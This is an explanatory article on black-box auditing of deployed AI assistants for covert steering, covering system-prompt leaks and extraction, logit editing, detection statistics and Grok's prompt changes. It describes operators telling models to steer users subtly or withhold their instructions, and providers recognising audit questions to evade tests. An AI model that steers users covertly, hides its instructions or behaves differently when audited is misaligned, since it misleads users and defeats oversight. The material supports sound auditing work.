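# Black-box auditing of deployed AI assistants for undisclosed steering

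## How an assistant can be steered without its users knowing

Black-box auditing is the testing of an AI system by people who can send it questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its inner workings. Researchers, journalists and regulators use it on AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They mostly want to know whether the answers favour a party, a product or a government's preferred account of events, and whether the company behind the assistant is responsible. An assistant consists of a large language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) and much other software, and almost any part of it can change what the user reads.

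A deployed AI assistant has a developer, which trained the underlying model, and an operator, which runs the assistant people use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a bank that puts its own name and instructions on another company's model is only an operator.

Steering occurs when any part of a deployed system systematically pushes answers towards some aim. Much of it is ordinary product design. For example, an operator that instructs a homework helper not to discuss gambling, and tells parents about the instruction, is steering it openly. Undisclosed steering is deliberate steering that users could not learn about from the product or the operator's published statements.

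One field experiment has measured what covert steering does to political opinions, and the effect was small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a two-option policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

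The three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy because they put people into openly persuasive conversations, and a chatbot cannot force anyone into one. That seems right for a policy on which people already hold a view. It applies less well to someone choosing between two unfamiliar products, who has no prior view to defend and may act on the answer at once. Even a shift of one percentage point can matter, since across ten million users it amounts to a hundred thousand people. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a conceptual paper on hidden steering, argues more generally that shifts too small to notice in any one person can add up across very many.

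### One question, seven layers

Suppose a café owner asks an assistant whether a higher minimum wage would be good for her town.

Her answer depends first on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer set by training the model to predict enormous amounts of text. If most of that text presents minimum wages as a question about lost jobs, the model will tend to do the same. The developer chooses the text, and the user sees no trace of that choice. Some developers release their weights, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of at least partial openness. Outsiders can then run the bare model and compare it with the product, though they may still not know what text it was trained on.

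The next layer is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The model learns habits here, such as giving both sides on wages or declining to take one. This layer also leaves no text for a user to find, but an outsider may have a published target to compare answers with, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models ought to behave. In a later essay, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that the target is usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. It also admits that training can inadvertently teach behaviour the document rules out, so a gap between target and answer proves little by itself.

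When the café owner presses enter, the operator's software places a system prompt before her question. This is a set of instructions, normally hidden from users, that the model processes before anything she typed. It is plain text, so an operator can change it in minutes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, reviewed system prompts from 88 commercial AI products and classified 3,249 instructions by whether they protect users or work against them. Nearly every product (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, and roughly 40% had at least one that worked against users. In one product, the operator told the model to "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation". In another, the operator told it to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking".

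The 40% is not a rate of steering, though, because Lin and colleagues also count careless instructions that don't steer users, such as one telling a tool to assume a command succeeded even when the expected output does not appear. They acknowledge that operators have partly legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a public prompt helps attackers and reveals design work.

System prompts sometimes become public because they leak, users coax the model into reciting them, or operators publish them. The text of instructions behind several of the 2025 incidents with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came to light in such ways. Publication is often partial. For example, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for current Claude models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including the café owner's if she has web search on,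 use versions that the page does not include.

With search on, the assistant looks for relevant pages and adds passages from them to the material the model works from, a step called retrieval. The operator decides which search engine and sources to use, and an answer about wages based on three studies from one think tank will differ from an answer based on three studies from its rival. Retrieval leaves the best trace an ordinary user is likely to get, because assistants often cite what they found, though the citations don't show which pages the search passed over. Citations can even reveal a change of configuration. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026), by Princeton researchers, reports that in one audit of ChatGPT before the US elections of November 2026, 78% of the voting-advice questions drew citations to Democracy Works,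 a voting-information source that OpenAI had integrated into the product. About a week after the vote, none did.

The assistant may also have notes from earlier chats, for example that the user owns a café and has complained about payroll. The user supplied these facts, but the operator decides which to keep and how to feed them to the model. ChatGPT users can turn this memory off and ask the same question again, so it is one of the few layers they can easily test themselves.

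Then the model starts to write. At each step it assigns a score to every possible next word, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word. Between the scoring and the drawing, other software can intervene. In Camargo's notation it adds λ·s(w) to the score of each word w, where s(w) is how strongly the intervention favours the word and λ is how hard it pushes. The new probability P′ then follows from the old one, P:

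P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ·s(w))

Suppose the model is equally likely to say "jobs" or "pay" when naming the main effect of a higher minimum wage. Adding 0.69 to the score of "jobs" changes the odds from even to two to one in its favor, because e to the power 0.69 is about 2. The model can still say "pay", and no single answer looks odd. A related technique, activation steering, changes the model's internal numbers as it runs instead of editing the final scores directly.

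Whoever hosts the model controls this layer, which may be the developer or the operator. Watermarking is a precedent already in commercial use, in which a company nudges word choices in a secret pattern so that it can later recognise its own text. Camargo says this shows only that such steering is feasible, and offers no evidence that any major provider shifts probabilities for political or commercial ends. If one did, there would be no hidden text to leak, but timing measurements or access to the word probabilities might still reveal the steering.

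Output filters come last. These separate programs check the finished answer and can block, shorten or replace it under rules that the operator or the model's host sets. The resulting stock refusal or broken-off answer is comparatively easy to notice, but a user who sees a refusal cannot easily tell whether it came from a filter or from a model that learned to decline.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, adds that operators route questions among several models, and that a new routing rule for some users or some hours of the day can change the assistant's behaviour even if every model stays the same. The café owner and her neighbour may therefore be using different models under the same name.

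### Slant without steering

Slant is a measured lean in answers, whether or not anyone intended it. If an auditor asks the minimum-wage question 200 times and the answers give twice as much space to lost jobs as to higher pay, the auditor has found slant. The operator may have ordered it, but the auditor would get the same result if the training text happened to focus on employment, or if the search engine ranked one popular study first. In either of those cases, perhaps nobody at the developer or the operator had thought about minimum wages.

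An operator can also instruct a model to play down higher pay without the answers becoming slanted, because the model fails to follow the instruction. Showing deliberate steering therefore requires both a test of the answers and evidence of intent, such as a leaked prompt.

Companies' public promises help to settle what counts as undisclosed. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. In its Model Spec, it also promises further transparency when it significantly adapts behaviour through system messages or because of local laws. An auditor can hold the company to these promises. However, the first covers only the intentional use of system messages, and an outsider cannot tell from an answer on a topic such as wages whether a system message slanted it or whether the company intended the slant.

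### What an auditor can see

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. White-box access means the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access means the deployment around the model, including system prompts, logs and the retrieval store, but not the weights. Black-box access means inputs, outputs and anything else observable from outside, such as response times.

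In a hypothetical case, a financial advice firm runs an assistant on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, as operator, can check its logs, prompts and retrieved documents and rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can, and can also test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator has only the bad advice and must infer the cause from it, with less confidence. The possible causes include a corrupted entry in the retrieval store and a malicious instruction that someone smuggled into the assistant's input, so the steering could be deliberate even if neither company intended it.

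Papers define the access labels differently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, grey-box access covers partial views of the system at work, such as a model's written reasoning or its word probabilities, while logs, documentation and training data count as "outside-the-box" access. It is clearer to say whether the auditor has the prompts, the weights, or permission to question staff and read their decision records. Staff and records matter most for establishing intent, because a decision to steer is more likely to appear in meeting notes than in the model's weights.

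According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators in January 2026 had only black-box access to models, through an API (the interface software uses to query a model). An API usually lacks the consumer app's system prompt, memory and filters. Anthropic, for example, notes that updates to the prompt in its apps do not apply to its API. An evaluator who tests the API and reports on the app may therefore miss three of the seven layers. Results can also become outdated when the model changes. Evaluators have had models change during a test, and have seen providers substitute weaker versions without notice under heavy load.

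Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but black-box work also has an advantage. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may never appear in controlled tests.

### Difference, cause and intent

An auditor examining the café owner's assistant might want to know whether its answers differ systematically, which layer causes the difference, or whether someone intended it. Each question requires different evidence.

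An auditor with only black-box access can establish a difference in an assistant's answers. An assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice, so the auditor asks the question many times and compares the answers with those given to a mirrored question, to another account, or by a rival product. The difference is real if it is clearly larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

Finding the layer responsible, which auditors call attribution, is a separate and much harder task because different layers can in principle produce identical answers (Camargo gives a proof). Auditors make progress by changing one layer, for instance by turning memory off, while holding the others as steady as they can. They can also check their guess against a system prompt that has become public.

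An auditor can know which layer caused a lean and still not know whether it was intended. Suppose the café owner's answer leans towards job losses because a line in the system prompt limits answers to 100 words, and the case for higher pay tends to come second and get left out. The operator wrote the line that caused the lean, but only to keep answers short. If the line had instead told the assistant to stress job losses, the intent would be clear from the wording.

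## What answers alone can and cannot prove

Two assistants built in different ways can give exactly the same answers, and Camargo proves it in a few lines. The proof starts from the earlier formula for editing word scores, in which software adds λ·s(w) to a word's score and so turns the model's own probability P(w) into the one the user gets:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ·s(w))

where ∝ means that the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

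Next, pick any other set of probabilities, Q(w), for the user to get. The only condition is that Q cannot include a word to which the model gives no chance at all. Camargo then sets

s(w) = (1/λ) · log(Q(w) / P(w))

Substituting this into the first formula cancels λ, and the exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves P(w) · Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w). The edited model therefore produces exactly the chosen probabilities, as does a second, unedited model that learned Q in training.

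Suppose the café owner asks which of two payroll services to use, and the model recommends Brand A and Brand B equally often. The assistant's operator wants it to recommend A 70% of the time, so it adds log(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, to A's score and log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, to B's. This multiplies A's probability by 1.4 and B's by 0.6, changing them from 0.5 each to 0.7 and 0.3. A rival company's model, trained on reviews that happen to praise A more, recommends A 70% of the time without steering. An auditor who asks each assistant 10,000 times will get A about 7,000 times from both. Asking another million times would measure the 70% more precisely but would not show which company had steered its assistant.

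Applying the same adjustment at every word makes whole answers match too. Camargo argues that hidden prompts, retrieved pages and training can also produce matching answers, but the formal proof covers only edited scores and shows only that a perfect match is possible. The paper is conceptual and reports no actual misconduct. A cruder edit, such as giving Brand A's name the same bonus in every conversation, might leave traces, such as mentions of Brand A in answers about something else.

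### What would break the tie

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the underlying model can compare its answers with the deployed assistant's. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses such a copy to try to catch API providers that advertise one open-weight model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look out of place.

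The researchers simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged each honest provider at most 6.9% of the time. But with ordinary user settings, it never detected an older release of the same model served from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

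Steering is hard to detect from answers alone because honest providers also differ from one another. They choose different sampling settings and add default system prompts, usually without documenting either. *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate such differences, so it would be a poor detector of steering by system prompt. It also requires the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

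Log probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each word was, let an auditor read off a probability such as 70% from one request instead of estimating it from hundreds. They break Camargo's tie only if the API reports the figures from before the edit, or if the auditor has a reference to compare them with. Access also varies by provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of the 11 API providers surveyed in March 2025 exposed at least some log probabilities. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave them for the 20 most likely words at each step, and Anthropic gave none.

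The operator could also prove what it runs. In remote attestation, secure hardware signs a record of the exact model, settings and code in use, and an outsider checks it against what the operator declared. Cai and colleagues see this as a route to real proof, but it depends on providers adopting it. Even then, as Camargo points out, a signature shows that a declared policy ran but doesn't show whether the policy was fair. Internal records, such as a log of who changed which instruction and when, could settle the matter more directly if the auditor can get them.

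### How many questions it takes

Detecting a difference is a more tractable problem, and its difficulty depends on how often the steering happens and how large its effect is.

If an operator steers on 1 prompt in 1,000, the probability that m random prompts all miss the steering is 0.999 to the power m. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit and 4,606 for a 99% chance. A hit is useful only if the auditor recognises it. A refusal may stand out, but one recommendation of Brand A will not if the unsteered model recommends A half the time.

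Auditors can do better than random prompts if they can guess the subject of the steering. If the steered prompts are all about the operator's owner, a few dozen questions about the owner may be enough. Srivastava proves that choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help in the worst case, where the steered prompts are so scattered that auditors can't use earlier answers to find more of them. Political or commercial steering is unlikely to be that scattered, because it concerns particular subjects.

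A more realistic worry is a trigger that the auditor's prompts never contain. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested almost entirely on clear roads and then driven in a snowy region. Similarly, an assistant that changes its answers only for accounts in one country would pass any number of tests run from another country.

Now suppose the steering is common but partial: the assistant refuses 14% of questions about one party and 34% about another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the size they care about (the power). With those conventions, and two equal groups of independent prompts, the standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

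n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. For 14% and 34% it gives 68, and slightly different versions of the formula give 70 or 71. For 14% and 16% it gives 5,000. The gap is squared in the denominator, so small slants quickly become expensive to demonstrate. An audit with 70 prompts per group that finds nothing has ruled out very little.

Auditors comparing two systems can use fewer questions if they put the same ones to both and analyse the difference in scores question by question. Miller (2024) gives an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, in which the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5. In that example, pairing the scores cuts both the variance and the number of questions needed by a third.

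### Seventy prompts or one prompt seventy times

The 70 prompts in each group have to differ from one another. An auditor who asks one question about each party 70 times learns a lot about how the model answers those two questions, but any difference may come from their wording rather than the party. For example, the model may respond differently to the word "corrupt", which appears in only one of them. More runs would repeat that effect.

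Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repetition is worth on a different task. They had seven open-weight models judge, ten times per item, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. If ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same item, N judgements carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

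independent ones. On the main, balanced set of items ρ ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Refusals may correlate more weakly or more strongly than that. But if ρ were 0.5, seven prompts run ten times each would count as about 13 independent prompts, although the auditor would have 70 answers on file.

The remedy is to treat all the answers to one prompt as a cluster and compute the margin of error from the clusters. Related questions, such as translations of one question or several questions about one passage, also belong in a single cluster. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the one computed as if the questions were independent.

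Repeating each question helps up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in each answer. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 6.6, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions.

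Żatuchin (2026) reports a similar result for brand recommendations in *The Dice Roll Method*. Across 250 questions, one or two runs of each were enough to tell the questions apart reliably. This result calls for some caution because Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method, and the first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs that turned out to rest on synthetic data. The corrected version advises auditors to work out the number from a small pilot.

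An auditor may care about only one prompt, for example to learn whether an assistant answers "Who won the 2020 election?" differently in two countries. Repeated runs of that prompt are then the right sample, and the conclusion covers only that prompt. NIST's *New Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider one.

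### Forty topics, two false alarms

An auditor who tests 40 topics at the 5% level should expect two "significant" differences even if the assistant treats every topic alike. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Publishing only the significant topics would therefore look convincing without being evidence of steering. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, warns that this problem is worse when data is easy to collect, because researchers can try many wordings and settings with little effort.

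In Holm's method, a common correction, the auditor ranks the 40 results from strongest to weakest and holds the strongest to a threshold of 0.05/40, the next to 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or below. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, which suits a first sweep that someone will follow up. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to all the comparisons run, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

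Correcting for multiple tests requires more prompts. At the strictest of Holm's 40 thresholds, telling 14% from 34% with 80% power takes about 140 prompts per group, twice as many as without correction. Auditors can often use fewer prompts by naming a few topics in advance, or by using the first sweep to find suspicious topics and testing those again on new prompts.

### The 2024 argument over access

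At the start of 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on queries. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that queries alone were not enough. An auditor who can only ask questions cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. The results also depend on which questions are chosen, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. A finite number of queries also cannot guarantee how the system behaves on other inputs unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

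They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals, along with documents, data and the company's own test results. One of their examples is a model that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor who sees only the answers can only look for instances of flattery, but one with access to the internals can also check whether the model represents a user as conservative or liberal at all. If it doesn't, that is much better evidence that it won't tailor its answers than any number of transcripts that show no flattery.

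Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a meaningful audit requires at least query access, because querying tests the system itself. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so inspecting either cannot establish what the finished model does. They compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car. They also treat it as a hypothesis test in which the auditor presumes that the company complies until the evidence against it is strong enough. The significance level sets how often a compliant company is wrongly accused.

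Cen and Alur's argument for black-box testing holds for steering. An auditor who had the full weights but couldn't see the deployment would miss a slanted line in the system prompt, while the answers users receive reflect both the weights and the prompt. But Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the model it claims to offer. An operator could likewise recognise a familiar political questionnaire and answer it without the steering. Outside tests therefore measure what users receive only if the operator cannot tell the auditor from a user.

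The disagreement was smaller than it seemed, because Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests cannot provide evidence of developers' intentions, which matter in assigning blame under much of US law.

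## System prompts that were leaked or published

A copy of the system prompt is direct evidence of what the operator asked the model to do. Outsiders now have copies for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and dozens of other assistants, though their quality varies.

### How prompts become public

Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). xAI opened a public repository of Grok's prompts in May 2025, after one of that year's incidents. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a July review of seven developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no comparable disclosure from the other five. OpenAI and Google disclosed no prompts for their leading systems. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu released model weights, so anyone who hosts those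 models can write a prompt for them, but kept the prompts of their own chat services private.

Anthropic and xAI have both published prompts for their chat products, though in April Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to do so. xAI's repository was still online about a year after its creation, according to *grok-prompts*, a page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects. But the repository has had at least one serious gap. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts on a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the published history of the repository, which xAI was updating by hand.

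Operators also leak prompts by mistake. Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its personas, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One prompt instructed the model to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

Most copies of unpublished prompts come from the assistants. The model processes the prompt as part of its text, so a user who asks in the right way can often get the model to repeat it. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, maintains one of the best-known collections. Its prompts run from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek report based on a Washington Post article.

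In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) assembled 1,309 prompts from company channels and popular community repositories. Of these, 1,107 belonged to small, single-purpose custom chatbots, such as one for teaching beginners German. Only 32 of the other 202 came from official sources.

The same researchers surveyed 109 people, and 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, though 73% of participants accepted that publishing them carries security risks. Only 27% wanted the full text, while 23% preferred a summary. An auditor needs the exact wording to test what an instruction does, though a summary might satisfy most users.

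### Checking that a copy is genuine

A language model can invent a plausible system prompt, so a recited one needs checking. Collectors usually start by repeating the extraction. Those who spoke to Lin and colleagues for the AISPA audit said they run it in several separate chats and check that the same text comes back, because an invented prompt would tend to vary. Repetition would not expose a false prompt that an operator had planted for the model to recite, because it would come back just as reliably as a real one.

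Another check is to compare copies from different collectors. For each of their 88 prompts, Lin and colleagues looked for the same product in five other repositories and calculated

overlap = 2 × matched characters / (length of one copy + length of the other)

which is 0 for texts with nothing in common and 1 for identical texts. Fifty of the 88 prompts had a counterpart. Of those, 22 overlapped by more than 70% and eight were nearly identical. The paper describes this as high overlap, which is generous, since only a quarter of the 88 prompts passed the 70% mark.

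Low overlap between two copies of a prompt isn't a sign of forgery. The audit's copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters, while another repository's has 237,000 because it includes full descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer file contained all of the shorter one, their overlap score would be only 60%. High overlap doesn't prove that a copy is authentic either, because two collectors may have copied the same source.

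A leaked prompt can be checked more reliably when the operator has published part of it. Anthropic published most of the Claude 4 prompt but left out the tool instructions, so Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, used leaked copies for those. If a leaked copy matches the published part word for word, the rest of it is more credible. For products with public code, Neumann, Pi and Singh checked the prompts against the code.

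Auditors also need to know the date of a copy and whether anyone has edited it. Johnson, a source for *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), tidied some of his Claude files to make them readable and said which one was closest to the original.

Confirmation from the operator is the best evidence. For example, Fortune (2025) quoted an xAI engineer who said the company had reverted a "problematic prompt" once people pointed it out.

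### Asking the assistant

A model's answers to questions about its system prompt are much weaker evidence than a recitation of the prompt. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version of Grok, for its system prompt and got nothing. The user then asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered yes. Another user later found that a display fault might be hiding the text, which weakened the apparent admission. Willison suggested that some of the text users had extracted may have come from web searches that found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

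A model generates answers about its instructions in the same way as any other answer. A leading question can produce a false yes, and the answer can draw on news coverage. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* printed Grok's explanation for repeating climate-denial arguments, which was that xAI, "under Elon Musk's direction", had taken steps to make the chatbot politically neutral. xAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, and Grok could have assembled the same explanation from public criticism of the company.

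Operators can also tell a model to withhold its instructions or mislead users about them. Neumann and colleagues note that some providers advise their business customers to have the model "respectfully decline" requests for its instructions.

Still, such answers can provide useful leads. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which its published prompt no longer mentioned. Claude described detailed rules for the tool and said they came from extra blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on. That fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version of the core prompt. But Willison used an OpenAI model to summarize how Claude's prompts had changed, in case the prompt affected Claude's opinion of it.

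### What 88 prompts contain

Lin and colleagues took their 88 prompts from six public repositories, including those of 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. The researchers looked for instructions bearing on eight matters:

- whether the product admits to being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- users' freedom from manipulation
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
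- fairness and neutrality

The researchers reviewed the prompts in three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 first marked every passage that might be relevant and labelled it protective or problematic. Six trained annotators then rejected weak suggestions and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the remaining passages, and a passage kept the label "problematic" only if all three agreed. The researchers set a higher bar for this label because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation.

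Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction, and 21 had protective instructions on all eight matters. Manipulation was the most common problem, affecting 18% of products. Much of it came from coding assistants and autonomous agents told to carry out a plan without asking the user first, which may be a bad idea but isn't political or commercial steering.

The paper's abstract mentions 3,249 instructions, but its final dataset has 1,818 distinct passages. The paper doesn't explain the larger figure, which may come from an earlier round of the review. Because a passage can count under more than one of the eight headings, the 1,818 passages produce 2,420 entries, 2,346 protective and 74 problematic. The finding that roughly 40% of products had a problematic instruction therefore rests on 74 entries, about two for each affected product.

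The experts classed another 29 passages, from 15 products, as a grey area. Some told the model to mimic a human. One read "Never end or suggest ending the conversation", which may keep a lonely user talking. Others let users override the product's default behaviour, told the model to avoid "woke" answers, or lifted restrictions on offensive content.

The headline figure leaves out the instructions about "woke" answers, which are among the most relevant in the collection to political steering. The audit also excluded instructions that define a product's basic function. That exclusion might also cover an instruction from a retailer telling its shopping assistant to recommend the retailer's own brands. The audit can therefore miss steering as well as overcount it. The sample also over-represents products whose prompts are easy to extract.

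Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15 to 38. Average prompt length more than tripled over the same period, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell.

A prompt can also mislead readers about how the assistant behaves. Willison says system prompts are often a list of things the model did before someone told it not to. For instance, OpenAI told its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. According to in.gr, the company apparently added the line after users noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Similarly, an instruction to treat parties evenly may mean that the model used to favour one of them, and it may still do so.

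### Running the model with and without an instruction

An auditor can find out what an instruction does by removing it. Suppose a café owner's assistant recommends payroll services, and a leaked copy of its prompt contains the line "Mention Brand A first when users ask about payroll." The auditor first writes down a prediction that Brand A will come first in answers about payroll more often with the line than without it, and that answers about tax or opening hours will not change.

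The auditor then asks the underlying model several dozen differently worded payroll questions through its API, once with the full leaked prompt and once with only that line removed. The rest of the prompt stays the same because the other instructions may also affect the answers. Finally, the auditor asks the consumer app the same questions. The table gives hypothetical results as the share of answers that mention Brand A first.

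| API, full prompt | API, line removed | Consumer app | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40% | 84% | The line works, and the app probably uses it |
| 85% | 40% | 41% | The line works, but the app has dropped it or never had it, or another layer cancels it |
| 85% | 84% | 85% | The model already favours Brand A, and the line adds little |
| 41% | 40% | 85% | Something else in the app favours Brand A |

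The third row is the easiest to misread, because an auditor with only the leaked line and the app's answers would see an instruction to favour Brand A and an app that favours it, and would probably conclude that the instruction was the cause.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) showed early on, in *Position is Power*, that text in the system prompt can change how a model treats groups of people. They told six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or union leaders. The models then wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the gap between its most and least negative scores across users, then averaged the gaps.

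In five of the six models, the average gap was 0.06 to 0.34 larger with the system prompt. GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt described the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on both left and right, when that information was in the user's message. The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, information about the user moved the rankings further from those given without it when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

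The paper attributes these effects to placement, but the wording also differed. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity, while the user's message said only something like "I am a socialist." That extra instruction could account for much of the difference, so the experiment can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of wording. It does show that a couple of sentences the user never sees can make descriptions more hostile.

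New York Times reporters later tested Grok with system prompts that xAI had actually used. According to The Decoder's article *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they applied prompts from different dates through Grok's API and asked 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to say under the prompt of 16 May 2025, but named the left under the prompt of 6 July, which included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers.

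By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved right, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The test is good evidence that the prompts changed the answers. It also shows that the direction of the change is hard to predict from the prompts' text, since few readers would have expected a third of the answers to move left. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers, though it may differ from the public version in other ways.

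The last step is to compare the prompt with the deployed product, and here a distinctive detail can be better evidence than a percentage. The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 forbids drawing well-known characters and gives an example. A parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison typed in the parent's request and got a refusal in almost the same words, followed by the offer of the axolotl. Any cautious model might decline to draw Sonic, but it is very unlikely to suggest the axolotl unless the app is using that text.

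A copied system prompt may not reproduce the app's behavior. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that adding circulated prompts to API requests did not reliably close the gap between the API and the app, and warned that the copies "may be incomplete or stale".

### What a known prompt leaves out

Even an exact copy of a system prompt shows only part of what shapes an assistant's answers. The prompt for Claude 3.7 included short fixes for well-known trick questions, such as how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". Anthropic removed them all from the prompt for Claude 4, yet the new model still answered correctly, according to an article published by O'Reilly. Anthropic had presumably trained the correction into the model. A developer could do the same with a political instruction, removing it from the published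 prompt without changing the answers.

Prompts also vary between chats. The published text for Fable 5.1 contains a placeholder that software replaces with the current date and time. An operator could fill other placeholders with a user's country or subscription, so a prompt extracted from one account may not match the prompt used for another.

Operators can also change a system prompt faster than auditors can test it. Neumann and colleagues tracked xAI's edits to the prompt of the "Ask Grok" feature on X over one week in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a similar line, and on 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An audit run on 10 July would have tested a prompt with neither line about political incorrectness, and anyone who later compared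 its results with the 12 July prompt could have misjudged both the audit and the prompt.

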